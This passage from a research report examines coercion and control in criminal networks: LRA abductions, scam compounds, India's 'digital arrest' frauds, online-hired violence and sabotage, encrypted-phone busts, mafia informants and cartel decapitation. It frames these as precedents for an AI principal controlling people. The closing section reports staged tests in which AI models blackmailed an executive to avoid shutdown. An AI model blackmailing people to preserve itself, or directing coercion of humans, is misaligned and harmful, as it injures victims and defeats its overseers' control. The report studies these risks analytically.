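| Knew where they were when they escaped | 38% | 49% |

Adults heard more propaganda than children but were less likely to feel allegiance, so children were probably easier to persuade. Children also found it harder to get home. One of Kony's bodyguards recalled him saying that he used young soldiers "because the adults always escaped".

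Overall, 31% of abductees had felt allegiance at some point, rising to 63% of those held for more than two months. The higher figure could mean that loyalty grew with time, that loyal people stayed longer, or both. But many described forgetting home and coming to see themselves as rebels. The attachment could end abruptly, often when they noticed that Kony's promises had not come true. One young man began to think of escape after realizing that the people abducted before him had all gone.

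### What fear could and could not produce

Fenoaltea's theory fits the LRA fairly well. It holds that pain suits hard work that an overseer can see, while rewards suit work that needs care. The LRA could make captives carry loot from the first night, but getting them to fight took much longer. Those who stayed more than two weeks waited an average of three and a half months for a gun of their own. Only 19% of male abductees said their commanders considered them dependable fighters, which to commanders meant that they would carry out orders and not try to escape.

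Scam work fits this pattern less well. Zanele had to play five characters and remember each one's story, which takes concentration and tact, yet the compound got her to do it by threatening her. Her supervisors could read what she wrote, punish mistakes, and see whether a target sent money. The syndicates also made the job simpler by having workers follow guidebooks, ask AI models how to reply, and often pass a target on to someone else once they had a phone number. These cases suggest that coercion can work even for difficult tasks, as long as someone can check the result.

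But threats could not give workers knowledge they lacked. Eva did not understand cryptocurrency, and punishing her did not make her better at selling it. The compounds treated some specialists differently. Women known as models, who appeared on video calls to reassure suspicious targets, earned more than other workers, could go outside and suffered less violence. The compounds recruited accountants through friends and relatives rather than false advertisements. The theory predicts this treatment for work that is valuable and easy to spoil, but there are other explanations. The compounds may have beaten models less because bruises would show on video calls, and any business might prefer to have a relative handle its money.

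A better test would compare coerced and paid people doing the same job, but nobody appears to have done this. Lawler and colleagues note that online fraud groups elsewhere are usually much smaller and rarely use forced labour, so the work does not require coercion. The compounds may rely on coercion because corrupt officials and weak local government make it easy to hold people captive.

An AI directing the workers could monitor typed conversations more cheaply than the compounds' supervisors did. But it needs people least for work done entirely by typing, and it may need another person on the spot to check that a physical errand was done.

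## Cases of control at a distance, by phone and message

Some workers held in scam compounds by guards and walls control other people by phone alone. The people they call are at home and could leave. This is remote coercion, meaning control by phone, video or message with no captor physically present. It is the closest human precedent for a software principal, which would also have no physical presence.

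### "Digital arrest" in India

In a "digital arrest", callers pose as police or other officials, accuse someone of a serious crime, and demand money while keeping the person on a video call. Indian law has no such procedure. Ashish (2026), a police officer, explains in *Digital arrest* that the law generally limits detention without a judge's authority to 24 hours and lets an arrested person meet a lawyer.

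The official figures show a steep rise and then a fall. A crore is 10 million rupees, worth about $120,000 in 2025.

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses (₹ crore) | Average loss per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 39,925 | 91 | ₹23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 339 | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 1,936 | ₹157,000 |
| 2025 | 58,249 | Unclear | Unclear |
| January–August 2026 | 21,928 | 647 | ₹295,000 |

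The figures up to 2024 come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' reply to parliament, *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), and include "related cyber crimes". The 2025 count comes from a status report to the Supreme Court, described in Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. The latest figures are from the Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026).

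ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026) gives much lower figures for 2025, of 17,264 cases and ₹644 crore. But the ministry had already reported 17,718 incidents to parliament for January and February 2025, so the two counts must cover different things. An official told ThePrint that awareness campaigns explain the decline. Most of the decline had happened by early 2026, since there were about 2,700 complaints a month in the first half of that year and 2,800 in July and August.

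The average loss has meanwhile risen about thirteenfold since 2022. Perhaps the campaigns protected people who would have lost small sums, while the callers became better at taking large sums from the victims who still believed them. A change in what the authorities count as digital arrest could also produce the same pattern.

### How long the callers kept control

The Supreme Court of India (2025) took up the problem after an elderly couple complained. It recorded that callers had shown the couple forged orders from the court itself and taken their life savings in two weeks. Callers controlled other victims for longer. A retired Delhi banker lost ₹23 crore in 31 days, Mathrubhumi reported, and a man in Jharkhand lost ₹1.2 crore over nearly two months, according to Business Today's *Saved Rs 1.2 crore for daughter's wedding* (2026).

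In 2025, callers kept a doctor in Gandhinagar under digital arrest for 103 days. She sold property, borrowed against gold and sent them ₹19.24 crore. DeshGujarat's *Gandhinagar doctor extorted of ₹19.24 crore during over 3-month-long ‘digital arrest’* (2025) lists at least five people she dealt with, among them a supposed police officer and two supposed prosecutors. The callers told her that police were watching her house, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gandhinagar woman doctor kept under ‘digital arrest’ for 3 months* (2025). She had no easy way to find out that these watchers did not exist.

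Frank on Fraud's *Bengaluru Woman Loses $3.8 Million in Six-Month Digital Arrest Scam* (2025) describes a software engineer who spent about six months under video surveillance, from September 2024 to March 2025. She made 187 transfers, roughly one a day, worth $3.8 million in total. This happened before a police officer told the Free Press Journal, for *India's Biggest Cyber Scam*, that the length of the Gandhinagar case was unprecedented.

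These cases are extreme. The Gandhinagar doctor lost about 650 times as much as the average complainant in 2026. The cases show that remote control of one person can last for months, but they are weak evidence of how long it usually lasts.

### Why victims obey

*Digital arrest in the cyber age* (Robert, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides the fraud into three psychological stages. The callers first establish their authority, then frighten the victim with accusations and urgency, and finally obtain compliance. The paper draws on Milgram's obedience experiments and on technology threat avoidance theory, which holds that people respond to a threat by judging how severe it is, how likely it is to affect them and how well they could cope with it. A false criminal charge seems both severe and likely to lead to arrest, and few people feel able to handle one alone, so obeying looks like the quickest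 way to end the danger.

The first two judgements correspond to *H* and *q* in the loyalty condition, the size of the punishment and the chance that it happens. The callers can't arrest anyone, but the Indian state can. The threat seems credible because victims who take the callers for police assume that disobedience will lead to prison, and an innocent victim also has reason to think that cooperating will clear things up. Gangs that extort money under the name of Los Rastrojos similarly rely on that group's reputation.

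Robert and colleagues argue, without new data, that obedience does not depend on physical presence, but Doliński found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room. Both could be right, because Doliński's participants had no reason to fear arrest if they refused, and such fear may make up for some of the authority that a voice on the phone lacks.

The account also says the callers aim for short-term domination, not prolonged control, which does not fit the Gandhinagar and Bengaluru cases. Panic alone seems unlikely to explain six months of daily payments, and isolation probably matters more in such cases. The callers typically forbid victims to speak to family, friends or lawyers, so nobody challenges the story. The Bengaluru woman also feared that the callers would harm her family. Her relatives were hostages in the economist's sense, although the callers may never have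 been near them.

### How the cases ended

In July 2026, callers kept a 75-year-old couple in Gujarat under watch for three days and told them to raise money. A bank employee noticed that the couple looked distressed and called the police, who explained the fraud before the couple had paid anything, as IANS reported in *Alert bank employee, Gujarat Police foil 'digital arrest' scam targeting elderly couple* (2026). One conversation with an informed outsider was enough to free them because the threat depended on a false belief. A mafia member who talks to the police, by contrast, is still in danger afterwards.

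Other victims had no such conversation until it was too late. The Bengaluru woman stopped paying in March 2025 but said nothing until after her son's wedding in June, so the callers kept her silent for about three months after the payments ended. A 76-year-old retired doctor died of a heart attack after about 70 hours of "digital arrest", and the fraudsters kept sending threats after her death, according to Frank on Fraud's *Retired Indian Doctor Dies After 70-Hour 'Digital Arrest' Scam* (2025). There seems to be no count of how many cases end because a relative, friend or bank clerk steps in.

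Police rarely reach the callers. Indian investigators said that the Gandhinagar fraud was run from Cambodia. Soon after the case became public, they had arrested one suspect, whose bank account had received part of the money. Even callers who never enter the country need people whose accounts can receive payments. NDTV's *Gold Sold, Deposits Broken* (2025) reports that the doctor's payments went to 30 accounts, while Gujarat Samachar put the number at 35. In another investigation, India's federal police identified 238 victims and 67 accounts that had received money directly from them. Account owners do not always know how criminals are using their accounts.

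A round-the-clock watch also takes a lot of labour. A week has 168 hours, and a compound worker on 16-hour shifts every day covers 112 of them. If each worker watches one call at a time, watching one victim takes 1.5 workers, in addition to the people who play officials and move the money. If each worker can watch ten calls at once, the same 1.5 workers can cover ten victims. Police reports do not usually say how many calls each worker watches. The five officials in the Gandhinagar case could have been five people, or fewer people playing several parts.

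### Attacks ordered through messaging apps

Digital-arrest callers mostly want money. In Europe, criminals also use messaging apps to get strangers to shoot people, plant bombs and set fires. Gangs in Sweden and Denmark have offered children as young as 13 up to €20,000 for an attack, according to OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025). By June 2025, Swedish networks had been linked to at least 25 violent acts in Denmark since April.

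Europol calls this business "violence as a service" and identifies four roles in it, which ASIS International describes in *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People*. An instigator orders and pays for the attack, a recruiter finds someone to do it, an enabler arranges weapons and transport, and a perpetrator carries it out. The division makes the instigator harder to trace. It also means one attack may require several people besides the attacker, even though all the orders go through a phone.

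Europol set up a task force called GRIMM in April 2025. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the task force's first 193 arrests into 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and 6 instigators. Organizers and helpers outnumber perpetrators by about two to one, but this ratio doesn't show how the networks are staffed, because the task force deliberately goes after recruiters. By April 2026, police had made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026).

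Police can arrest organizers who work from a distance. They arrested five suspected organizers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France in August and September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). Even if software replaced the instigator, police could still arrest a human recruiter or enabler.

The recruits seem to act mainly for reward. The Norwegian police's *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025) describes young people who join for money, status or a feeling of belonging. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* says criminals have "groomed or coerced" recruits, without separating the two. Some recruits may have started for the money and faced threats only later.

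These networks don't need lasting loyalty because they treat recruits as replaceable. In Hamburg, a young Dutchman shot a senior figure in Chechen organized crime over a territorial dispute. GI-TOC's *Child soldiers of Europe* reports that he apparently had no links to the city's underworld and had been brought in just for the shooting. Police arrested him. Such an attacker can't reveal much about the organization, but he also has little reason to protect it.

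Some online groups do use coercion from the start. Europol's *The rise of online cult communities dedicated to extremely violent child abuse* describes groups that use psychological pressure to make minors obedient and dependent. Abusers in these groups have made some children hurt themselves or other people, which shows that remote coercion can produce violence as well as payments. But the abusers often seem to want control and status for their own sake, so it is unclear whether the same coercion could support regular criminal work.

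### Sabotage for Russia

Russian intelligence services and their proxies have hired people online to commit arson and sabotage in Europe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 in 2023 and three in 2022. Not all of these involved online recruits, and the total leaves out plots that went unnoticed or looked like ordinary crime.

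Money was the usual incentive. In May 2024, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius after recruiters promised him €10,000 and a car. A Lithuanian court later sentenced him to more than three years in prison. In March 2024, Dylan Earl, a British man, organized an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Earl took instructions over Telegram from an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, and found accomplices through another man.

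The London attack succeeded, but Earl's contact had little control over it. The contact complained that the group had acted without approval and said payment would now be impossible. British police caught the group, and a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years. A principal whose only leverage is payment can withhold the fee after a mistake, but it cannot easily stop strangers from acting too early. A recruit who goes unpaid also has less reason to take another job.

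Handlers may also treat recruits as expendable. In March 2025, a bomb killed a 17-year-old and badly injured a 15-year-old who were carrying it through the Ukrainian city of Ivano-Frankivsk. Ukraine's security service said that Russian handlers had recruited the two online and set off the bomb remotely. If so, the handlers harmed recruits who were obeying them, which is a high *r* in the loyalty condition. Recruits who hear of such a case have a reason to refuse the next job, but those who work alone may never hear of it.

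Russia has reported a method that resembles digital arrest more closely. During waves of arson in 2023 and December 2024, many of the people who attacked recruitment offices, banks and other buildings were pensioners. Some said callers posing as officials had told them to do it, often after defrauding them. Russian authorities blame callers in Ukraine, but they have a motive to present political protest as fraud, so their account of any single case deserves caution. If the basic pattern is right, callers with no physical presence have got ordinary people to commit serious crimes within days. The callers seem to have relied heavily on deception, since many of their targets apparently thought they were helping the authorities or recovering their money.

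### What encrypted phones exposed

A principal that gives every order by message depends on the channel, and police have twice taken control of channels that criminals used. In one case, French and Dutch investigators gained access in spring 2020 to the network of EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 users, many of them criminals. They read messages for more than two months before the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away.

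By June 2023, the authorities had analysed about 115 million conversations and counted 6,558 arrests worldwide. Britain's National Crime Agency said the messages had helped it prevent more than 200 threats to life. Organizers were evidently using the phones to arrange violence, though they still needed people and places to carry it out. Messages also led Dutch police to shipping containers that criminals had converted into cells and a torture chamber.

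In the case of ANOM, the FBI secretly ran the service itself. A developer of encrypted phones, hoping for a lighter sentence, offered the agency a new device, which sent investigators a copy of every message. Criminals then sold the device to people who trusted them. By June 2021, more than 300 criminal groups were using about 12,000 devices, police had collected 27 million messages, and an international operation had led to more than 800 arrests.

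These cases support the concern about a software hub that holds everyone's secrets. Breaking into an ordinary gang exposes only that gang, whereas EncroChat and ANOM exposed hundreds of unrelated groups. But at most about 11% of EncroChat users were arrested, assuming each arrest was of a different user. For ANOM, the figure was about 7% at the time of the announcement. Police still had to identify the person behind each username, find them and bring a case that a court would accept.

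ANOM's users could not tell that the police were running the service. A recruit who takes orders from software and has never met the principal could not tell whether the police were behind those orders either. A well-informed recruit might therefore worry that obeying would create evidence for a prosecutor.

### Comparing the remote cases

| Type of case | How long control lasted | People controlled at once | Organizers per person | What people had to do | Main methods |
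| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital arrest | Three days to about six months in the cases described | One person or couple on a call; number per network unknown | At least five roles in the Gandhinagar case; true number unknown | Pay and keep quiet | Threats based on a lie |
| Gang attacks ordered online | Often one job; length of contact rarely known | Unknown | Often several, with separate roles | Injure, kill or destroy property | Money, status and belonging, with some coercion |
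| Sabotage for Russia | One job or a short series | Individuals and small groups | One known online contact for Earl's group | Burn or bomb property, sometimes people | Mostly money |
| Phone-directed arson in Russia | Apparently days or weeks | Usually one person | Unknown | Set fires | Deception and fear |

Control lasted longest when callers demanded the simplest task, a bank transfer, which one person can make and the callers can check at once. This fits Fenoaltea's view that threats work best when the task is easy to supervise. Violence requires someone to leave home, face a victim or a guard, and risk prison. Most organizers who wanted violence paid for it, and they generally asked for one act rather than months of service.

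None of these cases amounts to a coerced network run from a distance. The 238 victims in the Indian investigation never worked together, and probably few of them knew the others existed. Keeping them apart helped the callers, because victims who compared their experiences would have discovered the fraud. A network has to coordinate at least some of its members, so it could not keep them all apart.

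The record also omits many cases in which the control worked. A victim who still believes the callers has no reason to report them, and the Bengaluru case stayed hidden for about nine months after the first call. Others may never come forward, out of shame or fear. People who committed a crime on a caller's orders have even more reason to stay silent than those who only lost money. Police statistics on hired attackers also leave out those who were never caught.

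Failures go unrecorded too, because people who hang up in the first minute rarely file a complaint. Assuming each of the 21,928 Indian complaints in 2026 came from a separate victim who paid, the callers' success rate would be about 22% if they had tried 100,000 people and about 0.2% if they had tried 10 million. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether remote coercion works on many people or only on a few.

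## Statistical studies of how criminal organizations break down

Governments count murders, prosecutions and arrests more completely than remote coercion, and researchers have used these counts to study what happens to criminal organizations when the state changes its tactics. An organization may dissolve, so that its members stop working together and do not regroup, or it may split into separate groups that often fight each other. After a split, the members may commit more murders than before, even if the original organization no longer exists.

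### How Sicilian mafiosi began to testify

For decades Italian courts rarely convicted mafiosi. In 1969 prosecutors tried 64 men from the Sicilian town of Corleone over a mafia war with more than fifty murders, and the court acquitted all of them. No member of the mafia would testify, and few outsiders dared to.

*Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes how this changed in the 1980s. Buscetta and another mafioso, Salvatore Contorno, supplied most of the crucial evidence for a trial in Palermo, where the court convicted 360 of the 474 defendants in December 1987. Buscetta revealed that a commission of leading mafiosi ran Cosa Nostra, so prosecutors could argue that the bosses were responsible for crimes that others carried out for the organization.

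Few members followed Buscetta's example until 1991, when Italy began offering full or partial amnesty and a protection program to mafiosi who gave useful information. More than a thousand then agreed to cooperate, but rarely before they were under investigation, and many of the most powerful bosses refused even when facing several life sentences. Of the 833 former accomplices in the protection program in 2008, only 95 came from the 'Ndrangheta.

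### What a witness gains and loses

Acconcia and colleagues model the choice of a soldier under investigation. If he stays silent, he must go through a trial and may go to prison. If he testifies against his boss, he gets a shorter sentence but risks revenge. Let *S* be the full sentence, *p* the chance of conviction if he stays silent, *t* the strain of a trial, *L* the loss he expects from revenge, and *a* the share of the sentence that the state cancels. He testifies if

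(1 − *a*)*S* + *L* < *pS* + *t*

Suppose that *S* is 10 years, *p* is 0.5, *t* is as bad as 1 year in prison, and *L* is as bad as 4. Silence is then as bad for him as 6 years in prison, and he will testify only if the state cancels more than 80% of the sentence. If better courts raise *p* to 0.8, a discount of just over 50% is enough. With *p* still at 0.5, protection that cuts *L* from 4 to 1 has the same effect. But if *L* is 8, even complete immunity is too little, and the state would have to pay him as well. Acconcia and colleagues think such rewards may be necessary against violent or very cohesive groups such as the 'Ndrangheta.

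Leniency also makes crime cheaper for the boss, because a recruit who knows he can exchange testimony for a lighter sentence will accept lower pay for the risk. In the model, a small sentence reduction is still always worthwhile, because it persuades the soldiers who most dread a trial to testify. As the reduction grows, more of it goes to soldiers who would have testified for less. When Acconcia and colleagues add a second soldier, each becomes more willing to talk because the other might, much like the students who reported their cartel partners.

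### Crime and prosecution after 1991

Mafia murders in Italy rose to 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007, a drop of 83%. The pattern was similar in Naples, Reggio Calabria, Catania and Caserta, so the national figures are unlikely to reflect only the end of one mafia war. Bank robberies, which usually have nothing to do with the mafia, did not fall in the same way.

The main weakness of this before-and-after comparison is that other things changed at the same time. Italy introduced harsher punishments for mafiosi together with the amnesty, and the state stepped up its campaign against the mafia after the murders of Falcone and Borsellino in 1992. Other intentional murders also fell, from roughly 1,440 to 600, as implied by the ratio of mafia murders to other intentional murders, which dropped from about a half to about a fifth. Some of the decline in mafia murders may therefore have had causes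 that also reduced other murders.

The prosecution figures have a better comparison group, because Italian law distinguishes mafia associations from ordinary criminal associations and only members of mafia associations could get the new leniency. Acconcia and colleagues divided the number of prosecutions for each offence by the number of cases that police had reported. This ratio can exceed 1 because an informer may reveal crimes the police did not know about. It jumped in 1992 for mafia associations and later reached about 2, while it stayed around 1 for ordinary ones.

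Between 1993 and 2005, the mafia ratio rose by 0.116 a year in the provinces of the four southern regions where mafias are strongest, compared with 0.029 for ordinary associations. But the provincial figures begin two years after the law, so they cannot show whether the mafia ratio was already rising faster before it. Prosecutors may also have shifted effort towards mafia cases, or pushed for the law because they saw that many mafiosi were ready to talk.

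Acconcia and colleagues also studied court efficiency, comparing the number of new informers in each judicial district from 2000 to 2007 with the share of mafia defendants the courts acquitted. In the ten districts with the strongest mafias, higher acquittal rates went with fewer new informers. This fits the model, since a soldier who expects an acquittal has little reason to testify. But informers also help convict people, so the causation could run the other way.

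To address this, Acconcia and colleagues used earlier acquittals and earlier convictions for corruption to isolate changes in acquittals that new informers had not caused. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the acquittal rate reduced the number of informers in a district that year by about 2.6. The method assumes that past corruption convictions affect the number of informers only through the acquittal rate. That is debatable, since a wave of such convictions might also persuade mafiosi that their political protectors had lost power.

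The part of the organization that failed in Italy was loyalty, mostly below the top. Yet Cosa Nostra did not dissolve.

### How groups might reorganize

Criminals can also respond to leniency by changing who knows what. *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency* (Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, 2018) compares a partnership, in which two criminals know equally much about each other, with a hierarchy, in which a soldier knows less about the boss. The criminals choose between the two after seeing how generous the amnesty is.

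If soldiers know enough to convict their boss, the best policy is a generous amnesty, which breaks up hierarchies but lets partnerships multiply. If soldiers know little, as might be true of recruits who had only exchanged messages with software, a generous amnesty yields weak evidence. The state then does better with a less generous one, which is still enough to make partners betray each other and so eliminates partnerships.

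Loyalty also affects whether criminals form a hierarchy or a partnership. Very loyal criminals form hierarchies, because the boss can keep more of the profit and has no reason to fear the soldier. Criminals with little loyalty may also form hierarchies, but fragile ones. Partnerships appear only at intermediate levels of loyalty. Immordino and colleagues suggest that such responses could help explain why the Sicilian mafia has declined while looser groups such as the Camorra have become more prominent. They do not test this with data, but if they are right, falling numbers for one kind of organization may partly reflect criminals moving into another.

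### Racketeering law and witness protection in the United States

Buscetta also testified in New York, in the "Pizza Connection" trial of the mid-1980s, and later lived in the United States under a new identity. The American system was older than Italy's, dating from the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970, which contained both the racketeering law RICO and the legal basis for protecting federal witnesses. RICO makes it a crime to run an enterprise through a pattern of offences such as murder and extortion, so prosecutors can charge a boss who only gave orders. Most counts carry up to 20 years in prison, and some carry life. In 1986 a jury convicted leaders of three of New York's five Cosa Nostra families in a single case about the Commission.

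Judges can give shorter sentences to members who help prosecutors. Salvatore Gravano, the second-in-command of the Gambino family, admitted his part in 19 murders and testified against his boss, John Gotti, in 1992. Gotti got life in prison, and Gravano got five years.

The US Marshals Service has protected about 19,000 people since 1971. That total includes witnesses' relatives and witnesses against drug traffickers and terrorists, so it does not show how many mafiosi cooperated. It is hard to tell which measure mattered most, because federal prosecutors throughout the country could use all of them together. The American Mafia families lost many leaders and much of their income, but several still exist.

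### Removing leaders in Mexico

Leniency is aimed at members who might talk. Mexico's President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, instead made removing cartel leaders a priority and sent the army against the cartels. Critics blamed this policy for the rise in murders that followed, while the government's defenders replied that it had intervened where cartels were already fighting.

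In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) identified 18 cartel leaders and 119 regional lieutenants whom the authorities had captured or killed by the end of 2010, in 73 municipalities. Death certificates do not record whether a cartel was involved, so the researchers looked for the age and sex groups whose murders best matched official counts of drug-related killings. After running more than a million regressions, they chose murders of men aged 15 to 39.

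They then compared each municipality with an artificial twin, a weighted average of places where no cartel figure had been removed. They chose the weights so that murders in the twin followed the same path as murders in the real municipality before the capture. If murders afterwards rise in the real municipality but not in its twin, the capture is a plausible cause.

In the six months after authorities removed a leader, murders of young men rose by 36.5% relative to the twin, and murders in the rest of the population by 34%. The 73 municipalities averaged about 4.5 murders of young men a month over the whole period. At that rate, a 36.5% rise would mean roughly ten more deaths in six months. In the following six months, the estimates were still positive but no longer statistically significant.

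Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality itself. But in neighbouring municipalities with an airport, port, border crossing or similar transport link, official counts of drug-related deaths rose by 52% in the next six months.

Calderón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the violence. Members may fight over the vacant position, and rivals may attack a weakened cartel. Local cells may also turn to kidnapping and extortion once no one above them restrains them. On this account, leadership failed while recruitment and the drug trade continued. Calderón and colleagues also review a study by Bryan Price that found terrorist groups were more likely to end after losing a leader. Price argues that this is because terrorist leaders are hard to replace. A profitable drug route, by contrast, attracts replacements, so a cartel that loses its leader is more likely to split than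 to dissolve.

The main threat to the conclusion is that authorities do not choose their targets at random. An internal feud could both help them find a leader and cause murders afterwards. The twins match earlier murder trends, but they cannot account for a feud that has not yet turned violent. The analysis of leaders also covers few municipalities, only 13 in its narrowest version.

The calculations mostly hold up. According to FORRT's record of *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, other researchers reran the original data and code and reproduced 13 of 15 claims. The other two failed on technicalities, such as a *p*-value exactly on the threshold. But rerunning the code cannot test for a hidden feud.

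*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015), an independent study, used the timing of captures and data on where each cartel operated. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the effects came mainly from murders of working-age men, and domestic violence and infant mortality did not change. This makes a general deterioration in local life a less likely explanation. It is also a reason for caution about the "rest of the population" category in the other study, which includes men over 39, some of whom may have worked for cartels.

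*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (Phillips, 2015) found instead that violence fell at first and rose later as groups fragmented. The early fall appeared only when authorities arrested, rather than killed, a mid-level leader. An overview by the Mexico Violence Resource Project likewise says that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, but that beyond some point further fragmentation may not increase violence. The studies agree that removing leaders can cause violence, but disagree on how soon it does so and which leaders matter most.

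### More arrests or fewer recruits

In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) estimated how many people the cartels employ and how many they must recruit to replace the members they lose. Their model covers 150 groups, each of which gains members through recruitment and loses them through arrests, killings by rivals and internal problems such as dropouts. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the estimated deaths and arrests of cartel members from 2012 to 2022.

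By this method, the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and about 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022. In 2021, they recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in conflicts with rivals and lost 5,700 to arrest. They needed 350 to 370 recruits a week to avoid eventual collapse.

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues then projected deaths and membership to 2027. They compared each policy's projected results with 2022 levels, but the cartels would have grown even without a new policy. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, account for that growth.

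| Policy | Weekly cartel deaths in 2027, compared with 2022 | Members in 2027, compared with 2022 | Deaths compared with no change in policy | Members compared with no change in policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | +40% | +26% | – | – |
| Double the arrests | +8% | +6% | −23% | −16% |
| Halve recruitment | −25% | −11% | −46% | −29% |

In the model, doubling arrests therefore slows the rise in violence but doesn't stop it. Halving recruitment is also the larger change. At 2021 levels, it keeps about 9,650 people a year out of the cartels, while doubling arrests removes an additional 5,700 a year. The comparison doesn't cover what either policy would cost or how a government could achieve it.

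The model does give a deeper reason to focus on recruitment. For a single cartel with *C* members, let ρ be weekly recruits per member, *A* weekly arrests and ω the strength of the internal problems that grow with size. Membership then changes each week by

ρ*C* − *A* − ω*C*²

A cartel can keep a stable size only if ρ² is greater than 4Aω. The arrests needed to destroy it therefore rise with the square of the recruitment rate. If recruitment is 10% above the critical level, arrests must rise by more than 21%, because 1.1² is 1.21. This result assumes that the state makes a fixed number of arrests however large the cartel becomes.

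Critics doubted both the membership estimate and the policy advice. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) welcomed the attempt but noted that nobody knows how many of Mexico's dead and imprisoned belonged to cartels. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assumed 10% of deaths and 5% of imprisonments. If the true shares were twice as large, the cartels could be twice as large and the model would fit almost equally well. In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, Rojas (2023) similarly notes that the observed losses help to estimate the number of recruits, but a 1% recruitment rate among 100,000 members produces as many recruits as a 2% rate among 50,000. Rojas also asks why Mexico should not both cut recruitment and arrest more people.

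Caulkins and colleagues also argue that cartels would adapt. If American drug users paid 1% more, the cartels could use the extra $1.5 billion or so a year to raise wages by more than $8,500 for each of 175,000 members. This probably overstates how much the cartels would receive, because most of what users pay stays with dealers inside the United States. The objection is still serious, because Caulkins and colleagues know of no case in which traffickers gave up a highly profitable market because they could not find enough ordinary workers.

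A later model addresses some of this criticism. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) considers how Mexico could best divide its money between security forces and social programs, which make legal life more attractive. In the model, cartels can raise pay in response, but this takes up more of their revenue and encourages them to shrink.

The best division of the current budget between social programs and security would reduce total costs over 30 years by only 0.8%, and the two largest cartels would keep growing. With no limit on the budget, the best plan would raise payments to each person in the social programs to about three times their present level. Security spending would start at seven times its present level and reach about sixteen times within a decade. The cartels would shrink after about 14 years. The later work therefore no longer supports the claim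 that reducing recruitment is "the only way", because its best plan increases both social and security spending.

The later model also separates voluntary recruits, who compare the cartel's offer with legal work, from forced recruits, who have no choice. In the model, social programs reduce only voluntary recruitment, which is a major limitation when the network is coerced. The model also has no separate term for escape, which better alternatives would encourage.

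### El Salvador's mass detentions

El Salvador went far beyond doubling arrests. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, its legislature declared a state of emergency that suspended several rights, including access to a lawyer on arrest. Police and soldiers detained more than 80,000 people over the next three years, in a country of about six million. Officially recorded homicides fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024, and the gangs lost control of neighbourhoods where they had long extorted residents.

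However, most of the fall in the number of homicides, from more than 6,600 in 2015, came before the emergency. According to the US Treasury, President Nayib Bukele's government had secretly negotiated with gang leaders during part of that time. Official counts also leave out some deaths, including killings by the security forces. The detentions probably caused much of the later decline, but comparing one country before and after them cannot show how much.

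Human-rights groups have documented torture, arrests based on anonymous tips and hundreds of deaths in custody. Courts have tried defendants in large groups, which makes it hard to weigh the evidence against each person. Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people, roughly one in ten of those detained by then.

El Salvador's mass detention removes gang members faster than the gangs can replace them, even if the members stay loyal. The 2023 projections by Prieto-Curiel and colleagues did not test detention on this scale. To detain the same share of its population, Mexico would have to lock up about 1.7 million people, nearly ten times the estimated number of cartel members. It is also unclear whether El Salvador's gangs have dissolved, because many of their members are in prison together, and prisoners can form gangs, as the PCC's founders did in São Paulo.

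## Tests and incidents in which AI systems pressed or hired people

The direct evidence about AI systems is newer and much more limited than the evidence about human-run networks discussed so far. It consists of staged tests, in which researchers watch what a model does to an imaginary person, and a few incidents and trials in which software dealt with real people.

### A blackmail test from 2025

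In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, often resorted to blackmail in a staged test. A month later *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, extended the test to 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at an invented firm. It learned from the firm's mail that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the models threatened the executive, which nobody had told them to do.

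Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version it blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs. The models faced replacement and had a goal that clashed with the firm's new direction. When the researchers removed both conditions, no model blackmailed anyone.

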